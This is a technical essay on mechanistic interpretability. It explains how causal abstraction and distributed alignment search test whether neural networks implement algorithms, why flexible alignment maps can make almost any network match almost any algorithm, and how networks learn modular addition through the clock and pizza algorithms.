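Even an IIA of 100% doesn't show that the full consistency condition holds, because IIA compares only outputs. Suppose we claim that the whole first hidden layer of the hand-built comparing network represents the count. Replacing the layer's activations with those from a source input always gives the source's answer. Replacing the count in the counting algorithm does the same, so the IIA is 100%. But the layer's activations are identical for counts of 0 and 2, so they can't represent the count. To catch this, researchers also have to check that the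 activations determine the value of the variable they are claimed to represent.

### Equality in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the network that answered perfectly on new random vectors. They compared three algorithms: the one that computes both equality relations, and the two rivals that represent only the relation in the first pair or only the identity of the first item. These are the best results at the first hidden layer:

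| Way of matching variables with activations | Both relations | First relation only | Identity of first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over groups of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Groups of units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The network behaves just as the algorithm with both relations predicts when a rotation is used, but the best score without one is 0.73. One dimension per relation in a 16-unit layer is enough for a score of 0.88, and two dimensions give 0.97.

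The high score for "first relation only" is consistent with this. A network that has both relations must have the first one, so swapping it should have the predicted effect whether the network has both relations or only the first. The third algorithm is a real alternative, and it scores no better than guessing.

The failure to find matching units is less conclusive than the success with rotation. The search covered only blocks of neighbouring units, although the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Its best match scored 0.60, while the groups of units closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, and an untested grouping might score higher still. Even if no single units matched, that would show only that the variables are spread across units, which the rotation accounts for.

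A more serious worry is that DAS might produce a good score for any network. The published scores come from training data and are the best of three attempts, which would be troubling if the method were very flexible. But a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorise the 640,000 training examples. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which got the task right half the time. The score rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, which gave DAS many more random patterns to exploit. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the hidden layer is small.

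They then tested whether the representation of the first relation merely stored the first two items. If it did, a second rotation should be able to isolate the identity of one of them. The score for this was about 0.51, so the network seems to have computed whether the items match and discarded their identities. Their language experiment shows why this is the strongest part of the result.

### When a variable has not been computed yet

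For that experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it further to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments.

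A short program can solve the task by checking whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and reversing the result if there is a negation. BERT also solved the task perfectly, and the experiment tested whether it had variables for entailment and negation. DAS searched for them in the vector that BERT uses for its final classification, which has 768 numbers in each layer. At the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 100%. Matching the variables with single units instead gave an IIA of 51%.

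The researchers could split the representation of entailment almost perfectly into representations of the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. So although the entailment result looks as good as the equality result, BERT was apparently storing "taxi" and "car" at that point, rather than the fact that one entails the other.

Adding a layer to the counting network shows how this is compatible with a perfect score. Suppose that the first hidden layer copies the four items and the next layer counts the ones. If we swap the copies of the first pair, the network answers correctly for the new combination of items. The comparing algorithm predicts the same answer when we swap *B*₁. It therefore gets an IIA of 100% at the copying layer, even though the comparing happens only in the rule that converts activations into values of *B*₁, not in the network.

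So a perfect match does not by itself show that the network has computed a variable by the layer where the match occurs. Trying to split the representation addresses this problem. The split would succeed on the copying layer and on BERT's ninth layer, but it fails on the equality network. BERT may still compute entailment in a later layer, but the match at the ninth layer is not evidence that it does.

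Some of the match in the BERT result may also be due to overfitting. The researchers learned a rotation in 768 dimensions, which has almost 295,000 adjustable angles, from 24,000 examples, and the scores are again from training data.

### Connecting unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a different way for a swap to produce the right output for the wrong reason. They imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output, but a rotation can make gender seem to control the verb.

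Here is a version with numbers. Let the gender neuron be −2 for "The man next to the counter" and 2 for "The woman next to the counter". Let another coordinate, which does control the verb, be −1 for both because both subjects are singular. The model produces "are" if this number coordinate is above 0. Now rotate by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

(gender + number)/√2 and (number − gender)/√2

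Suppose we take the first rotated coordinate from the sentence about the woman and the second from the sentence about the man. Both are 1/√2, so rotating back gives a gender of 0 and a number of 1. The model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", as if feminine subjects took plural verbs. The rotation combines a direction that distinguishes the two sentences with an unrelated one that changes the verb.

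This algorithm is easy to reject, since the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" when nobody intervenes. But Sutter and colleagues also found such features in trained models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their linear maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient, even when the maps are this simple.

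In the imagined model, changing the gender neuron alone would not affect the verb, which would expose the false connection. This check is harder to run in a trained model, because nobody knows beforehand which directions the map has joined, and a direction that distinguishes the inputs may have some influence of its own.

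## How many algorithms can be read into the same network?

One system can seem to run many different algorithms, which is the converse of one algorithm running on many systems. Even a rotation can connect unrelated directions in a network, and more flexible maps can match almost any network that solves a task with almost any algorithm for that task.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before large neural networks existed. On one early account, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that its changes match the computation's steps. Putnam argued in 1988 that almost anything meets this condition, and John Searle argued in 1992 that even a wall could then count as running a word processor.

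Suppose a program alternates between two states, P and Q. A rock in the morning sun is at 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees in four successive minutes. If we map 20 and 22 to P and 21 and 23 to Q, the rock goes through the sequence P, Q, P, Q, just as the program does. The rock is never at the same temperature twice, so we could map its temperatures to any other sequence of four states without assigning two states to one temperature.

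David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this mapping is not enough for implementation because it covers only what the rock actually did. A program also specifies what would have happened from a different starting state or with a different input. The mapping also treats the rock's state as a single item, while Chalmers described a computation's state as a list of components, like the variables *B*₁ and *B*₂ in the comparing algorithm. Each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do, but nobody has found such parts in a rock.

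Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements, because interventions test what would have happened under other conditions and each variable has its own group of coordinates. But researchers choose the coordinates by translating the network's activations, and a flexible enough translation can produce whatever parts the algorithm requires.

### Any algorithm for the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a proof of this. The alignment map may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, and the interventions are interchange interventions, including ones that copy a value from a run with its own interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

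1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would lead the rest of the network to give it.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
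5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some map.

The look-up network for binary equality illustrates how the proof works. It has sixteen hidden units, one for each possible input, and none for either pair. If we read any output above 0.5 as "no", the network meets all five assumptions, so there must be a map under which it implements comparing.

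To build the map, we give each input a serial number, such as its value as a binary number, so 1011 becomes 11 and 0001 becomes 1. We translate the hidden activations for 1011 into a list of sixteen 11s, and those for 0001 into a list of sixteen 1s. The first position in the list stands for *B*₁, the second for *B*₂, and the rest are spare. An 11 in the first position means the input is 1011, whose first pair differs, so *B*₁ is 0. Every position holds the input's serial number, which is enough to work out any variable.

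Now we swap *B*₂, with 1011 as the base and 0001 as the source. The list becomes 11, 1, 11, 11 and so on. No input produces this list, so we can choose which hidden activations it translates back into. In the comparing algorithm, this swap changes the answer to yes, so we pick hidden activations for which the network's output is below 0.5 and which we haven't used for any other list. Repeating this for every combination gives a perfect match.

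The general proof does the same layer by layer. There are always unused activation vectors left, because the inputs and swaps are countable and the vectors are not. Real computers round their numbers, so the supply is finite, but even sixteen 32-bit numbers allow 2⁵¹² combinations.

In this example, all of the comparing happens in the map. We worked out the algorithm's answer for each combination and found activations that would produce it. The network only had to output yes for some activations and no for others. We could use the same method to make the network implement counting.

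With unrestricted maps, the distinction between weak and strong equivalence therefore almost disappears. A network that gives the same answers as an algorithm also implements it, as long as the network is big enough and different inputs produce different hidden activations. The hand-built counting network is an exception because some inputs, such as 0011 and 0101, produce the same hidden activations, and no reversible map can separate them.

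Large networks may still meet the result's assumptions. The researchers prove that a Transformer with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct with probability 1, if rounding is ignored, and they observed no collisions in their small trained networks. They are less sure of the third assumption, since some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens.

### A circuit with a contrived match

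Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Their own example of a contrived match is a circuit called M*, small enough to check by hand. It solves the binary equality task with three variables besides the four items:

- *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- *D*₂ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, computed from all four items in one step.
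- *C*, the output, copies *D*₂.

Nothing depends on *D*₁, so changing it never changes the answer. Even so, a reversible translation turns M* into the comparing algorithm. We let *B*₁ be *D*₁, and let *B*₂ be 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 if they are not:

| First pair | Second pair | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
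| different | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values of *B*₁ and *B*₂ are correct in every row, but we can see the contrivance when we intervene. Suppose the input is 1111 and we set *B*₁ to 0 in the comparing algorithm. *B*₂ stays at 1 because the second pair still matches, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ differ and the answer changes from yes to no.

To do the same in M*, we have to set *D*₁ to 0, but *D*₂ would still be 1, so the answer would still be yes. The translation would also set *B*₂ to 0, so we would have changed both variables instead of one.

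*B*₂ has to keep depending on the third and fourth items. With *D*₁ at 0, *B*₂ is 1 exactly when *D*₂ is 0. So *D*₂ must be 0 when the second pair matches and 1 when it differs. Setting *B*₁ to 0 therefore requires both fixing *D*₁ at 0 in M* and replacing the mechanism of *D*₂ with one that only checks whether the third and fourth items differ. On the input 1111, the new mechanism gives 0, and the answer is correctly no.

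M* has no variable for the second pair, so the experimenter has to build that comparison into the intervention. But in the hand-built comparing network, the experimenter can set *B*₁ to 0 by changing only two units' activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that someone who solved the task as M* does might not seem to have found the comparing algorithm.

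### Fitting flexible maps to real networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether such maps can be found in practice by repeating the distributed alignment search on the equality task with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged and matches variables with groups of units. The linear map is essentially a rotation. The non-linear map is a neural network designed to be reversible, with up to ten layers. The paper measures IIA on inputs that were not used to fit the maps.

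The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers for the two algorithms that compute a relation, either for both pairs or only for the first. Their scores then fell substantially at the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had nearly perfect scores at every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps would therefore conclude that the relations were available early and hard to find later, a difference that non-linear maps don't show.

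The algorithm that stores the identity of the first item stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. (Strictly speaking, the inputs here can't be listed, because they are vectors of real numbers.) The researchers suspect that their reversible networks were too small to express the map, because further tests indicated that the hidden activations still encode the first item.

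For the algorithm that computes both relations, the most flexible map gave an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they had not learned the task. A perfect match is impossible for them because, without a swap, translating the activations and back changes nothing, so the network's wrong answers remain wrong. But when a swap produces a new combination of coordinates, a flexible map can send it to activations that happen to give the right answer.

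The researchers then studied language models on a task called indirect object identification. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and if Mary gives the drink, it should continue with "John". They tested an algorithm that uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then answers with the other name. If we take the value of this variable from a sentence that repeats its second name and insert it into the first example, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

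The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Of the four sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were still random. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, also matched it, though less accurately.

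The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So a high score from a linear map may be evidence that the model has learned the algorithm, but a high score from the eight-layer map is no evidence of this.

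### Many explanations of one tiny network

The problem also arises when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation in that case. They trained networks so small that they could check almost every possibility, starting with one that computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units each.

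They searched for explanations in two ways, following two common approaches in interpretability research. In the first, they started with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce the behaviour. They kept a proposed circuit if it still gave every answer correctly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label each unit in the circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its variables, accepting only matches with a perfect IIA.

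The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 altogether. The other approach was tried with only two of the 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that a network of this depth could implement. Both passed, and together they could be matched with the units in 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations:

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect matches with an algorithm |
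|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. The counts of circuits and interpretations are lower bounds because the researchers left out the denser circuits and did not consider gates spread over several units.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, both locations are correct. The search that starts with circuits also uses a fairly weak test, because it checks the labels against ordinary activations without swapping any values. The finding that two different formulas both reached a perfect IIA is harder to dismiss.

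It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, each with at most three units. But when they trained a small network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four gates. When the same units have to do more, there are fewer ways to explain how the network does any one thing. In each case the alternatives describe a single network, whereas separately trained networks may actually have learned different algorithms.

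### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. This excludes M*. To see why, suppose *D*₁ and *D*₂ are ordinary numbers and the answer counts as yes if *D*₂ is above 0.5. After any linear map, *D*₂ is the sum of two contributions, one from the coordinates for *B*₁ and one from all the other coordinates. When we swap *B*₁, the first contribution comes from the source and the second from the base.

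Let the source's contribution be *p* for some source whose first pair matches and *q* for one whose first pair differs. Let the base's contribution be *r* for some base whose second pair matches and *t* for one whose second pair differs. The comparing algorithm requires four results:

- *p* + *r* > 0.5, because both pairs match and the answer is yes.
- *q* + *t* > 0.5, because both pairs differ and the answer is yes.
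- *p* + *t* ≤ 0.5, because only the first pair matches and the answer is no.
- *q* + *r* ≤ 0.5, because only the second pair matches and the answer is no.

Adding the two "yes" lines gives *p* + *q* + *r* + *t* > 1, while adding the two "no" lines gives *p* + *q* + *r* + *t* ≤ 1. These can't both be true, so no linear map makes M* implement comparing.

The look-up network fails for the same reason, since its output is also a weighted sum of the hidden activations. The same argument probably explains the fall at the third layer of the trained equality network. That is the last layer before the answer, which depends on weighted sums of its activations. The poor results of linear maps there were therefore correct, because the network had no later layer in which to compare the two relations.

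But the restriction doesn't exclude every doubtful match. In the look-up network, we can match the whole hidden layer to the count of ones. Each row has a definite count, and copying the layer from a source gives the source's answer, just as replacing the count would. So the look-up network implements counting without any translation. The same problem arose with BERT, where a layer appeared to contain a variable that the network had not yet computed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues' parasite features are another difficulty for nearly linear maps. The many explanations of the "exclusive or" network didn't depend on flexible maps.

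Linear maps may also miss real structure. The small recurrent networks with onion representations stored lists in a way that linear maps could not separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. This gives some support for allowing only linear maps, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so they would probably have missed any exceptions.

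A better argument for linearity is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract, though this doesn't guarantee that the network's representations are linear. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely than non-linear ones did. The researchers were inclined to take this as evidence for linear representations, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, so the map may have supplied part of the solution.

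### Penalising complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but require a more complicated map to score better than a simpler one. Researchers who study probes had the same debate, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property that the network doesn't represent. They proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity, but never agreed on how much accuracy should justify a given level of complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after the same difficulty with alignment maps.

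Researchers can compare a map's scores on trained and untrained networks without first deciding whether networks in general have linear representations. A high score supports an algorithm only if the same kind of map would be unlikely to score as highly on a network that does not run that algorithm. The eight-layer map scored almost the same on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model before and after training, so its high score after training is little evidence that the model runs the algorithm. Linear maps scored very differently before and after training, so a high score from them is stronger evidence.

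The control with random weights is limited, however, because it tests only one kind of network that does not run the algorithm. M* and the look-up network solve the task perfectly by other means, and a map that failed on random networks might still succeed on them. A more demanding control would include networks built or trained to use a known rival procedure.

Simplicity is also a poor way to choose between explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

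### Maps that can be learned

Another reply is that a map should count only if researchers can find it from a reasonable amount of data. The proof constructs its map as a kind of table, using complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps. That fits the result for the algorithm that stores the first item, which stayed near 50%, but not the results for the algorithms that compute relations or the one for repeated names, where maps learned from examples reached high scores, sometimes on networks with random weights.

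Whether a map can be learned also depends on the type of map, the amount of data and the training procedure. If the maps for the first item failed because the reversible networks were too small, larger ones might succeed, and the equality network would then seem to implement another algorithm even though it had not changed. A condition on learning can therefore exclude matches only relative to a stated choice of all three.

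Testing a map is more useful when the test data differ in kind from the data used to fit it. A map for indirect object identification that was fitted on one set of names had low IIA on entirely different names. Prediction on new kinds of input is therefore a further test, which a map can fail even when it does well on new examples of the kind it was fitted on.

### Implementation made cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. On their view, a network can implement an algorithm under any reversible translation, but not every true statement of this kind explains much. They defend this view with the interventionist account of causation. If a map satisfies the consistency condition, we can use it to manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts. The manipulations are also modular, meaning we can set one variable without disturbing the others. Even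 M* meets this standard if we are prepared to replace its mechanisms.

This keeps the definition simple and avoids having to decide which translations are natural. But if every large enough network that solves a task and keeps its inputs distinct implements every algorithm for that task, then learning that one such network implements comparing tells us nothing more about it. The control that the map provides isn't evidence for comparing either, since another map would provide the same kind of control in terms of counting.

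Implementationalism would also become trivially true. Any such network would exactly carry out a symbolic algorithm, and an eliminativist could agree without giving up any substantive claim. The dispute between implementationalists and eliminativists is only worth having about a narrower relation, in which the network performs most of the computation and the map performs little.

Geiger, Harding and Icard place the narrower requirements on explanation, not implementation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with untested inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either. They therefore argue that the map should pick out representations the system uses when it generalises. They do not think these representations must always be linear, and they expect the right restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

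Méloux and colleagues consider a more permissive response: accepting more than one explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, two accounts of a network might both be useful for predicting and controlling it. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the accounts claim. It can be true both that one set of manipulations makes the network behave like a comparing algorithm and that another set makes it behave like a counting algorithm. But if one researcher claims that the network reaches its answer by comparing the pairs and never counts the ones, and another claims that it counts the ones and never compares the pairs, they can't both be right, however well each map scores.

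## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Two incompatible accounts of how a single network reaches its answers can't both be right, but two separately trained networks may reach the same answers in different ways. Philosophers have had trouble finding clear cases of multiple realizability among brains. Researchers can look for them in artificial networks by training hundreds of copies on one task and examining the inside of each.

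The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number *n* and keeping the remainder. Clock time works this way with *n* = 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. It became almost perfect on those only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

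Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights and activations that the network treats addition as rotation. Researchers now call this the clock algorithm. It places each number *t* on a circle at the angle *wt*, so that its coordinates are cos(*wt*) and sin(*wt*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/*n*, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network then finds the point for *a* + *b* with two trigonometric identities:

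cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it scores each candidate answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

On an ordinary clock face, with *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round than the one before. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The candidate answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

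With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer, and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network separates them better by adding up scores from five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 nearly ties with the correct one. But its scores on the other four circles are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If the circles have equal weight, its total is 1.40, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

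Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, without changing the network's accuracy.

This network answered the training pairs in two different ways at different times. After about 1,400 passes it had memorised them, and its answers did not depend on the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, rotation gradually replaced memorisation, although the answers to those pairs stayed the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later explanation of the change, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The training penalty on large weights affects the two circuits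 differently because one is more efficient.

### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks don't always learn the clock. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which a Transformer can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks to add modulo 59 with attention held constant. These networks could only add the two points before passing them to the hidden units, but they still learned the task.

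Zhong and colleagues called the new method the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge. It takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. Here are four examples on the clock face:

| Numbers | Answer | Midpoint | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 195° | 0.97 |
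| 10 and 3 | 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | none | 0 |

Doubling the direction gives the answer. Twice 15 degrees is 30 degrees, the position of 1, and twice 195 degrees is 390 degrees, the same position after a full turn. Since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value, the doubling doesn't require multiplying *a*'s coordinates by *b*'s.

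The pizza algorithm scores the correct answer poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The score is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, the distance in the last column of the table, whereas the clock algorithm's score is always 1. For 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

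Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to small changes in the vectors for *a* and *b*. It should be 1 if the network adds the vectors first, because the same change to either one then has the same effect. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the score for the correct answer depends mostly on *a* − *b*, as it does in the pizza algorithm, and closer to 1 if it does not. Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks' accuracy with only three circles.

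| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, the network with constant attention was right 32.8% of the time, and it failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched rather sharply from the pizza to the clock. A few seemed to be hybrids, perhaps with some circles of each kind.

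Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers arranged their number vectors in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study. Some of these arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

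### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The two had previously looked like a clear example of multiple realizability in trained networks.

Suppose we want to find a number from 0 to 90. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees exactly one match for any pair of remainders, provided that the divisors have no common factor and the range contains as many numbers as their product, here 7 × 13 = 91.

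The theorem doesn't help directly with 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues think that networks use approximate versions of these groups. With *n* = 67 and a frequency of 11, for instance, each number is 11/67 of a turn further round than the one before. Six steps make 66/67 of a turn, so 0, 6 and 12 land close together, and a hidden unit that responds strongly to one of them also responds strongly to the others. Each frequency produces different groups, and only the correct answer belongs to the right group at every frequency. For example, the answer modulo 113 that was too high by 8 scored well on three of the five circles and badly on the other two.

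McCracken and colleagues examined ordinary feed-forward networks as well as Transformers of the clock and pizza types, with one to four layers. In every network's first layer, the total input to a hidden unit was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Replacing the units with fitted waves usually didn't change accuracy, though deeper Transformers needed more complicated waves in their later layers.

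Their theory also implies that a network needs few frequencies, and that the number should grow only with the logarithm of *n*. For *n* = 113, their formula implies a probability of at least 0.87 that five frequencies chosen at random would give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer. Nanda and colleagues' network had five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues confirmed the slow growth for many values of *n*. They also found that networks adding modulo 66 preferred frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact.

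One exception is feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors, which use every available frequency, about *n*/2 of them. Adding a layer or learned vectors reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers challenges the clock more directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the wave formula for a first-layer unit,

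cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the units depend only on the sum of the two points, which is just twice the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts vary independently, the units keep the two points separate.

In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts nearly matched, whether attention was ordinary or constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the units they examined formed the same flat disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Even the dependence on *a* − *b*, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as decisive evidence for the pizza algorithm, appeared in the clock network's hidden units. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock does not arise naturally. The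 networks do end up with something like an angle for *a* + *b*, but they compute it from the midpoint.

Another type of network received the vectors for the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks kept the points separate and needed four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family of solutions, because adding the points turns the four-dimensional shape into the disc.

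### Sameness at different levels

The shared disc doesn't cancel the earlier measurements. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks still respond differently to small changes in the number vectors. So whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the algorithm:

| Description | Networks it fits |
|---|---|
| Returns the remainder of *a* + *b* | Every accurate network, and a look-up table |
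| Narrows down the answer with several waves | Both the clock and pizza types, and networks that keep the points separate |
| Passes through the midpoint of *a* and *b* | Both the clock and pizza types |
| Gives the correct answer the same score for every *a* − *b* | An ideal clock |
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Nanda and colleagues' network |

McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving further out. Programs that store the points still to visit in different ways can have quite different machine code, but it is natural to say that they run the same algorithm.

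The right level of description depends on what we want to know. We can use the shared description in terms of waves to estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a larger *n*. But to predict which sums will fail after we remove all but one circle, we need to know how the score depends on *a* − *b*.

Almost any two networks fit the same description if it is abstract enough. "It transforms the numbers and then picks an answer" fits the look-up table too. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative, because it rules out a network with a separate unit for each pair and makes predictions about the number of frequencies. But it would be circular to call two networks' solutions "the same algorithm" just because one description fits both.

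### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so their test uses a sample:

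1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't belong to the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the algorithm as it was.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.

If the two networks have the same interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is then 1. If the variant is closer in 20 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0, and if it is closer in 15, the score is 0.5.

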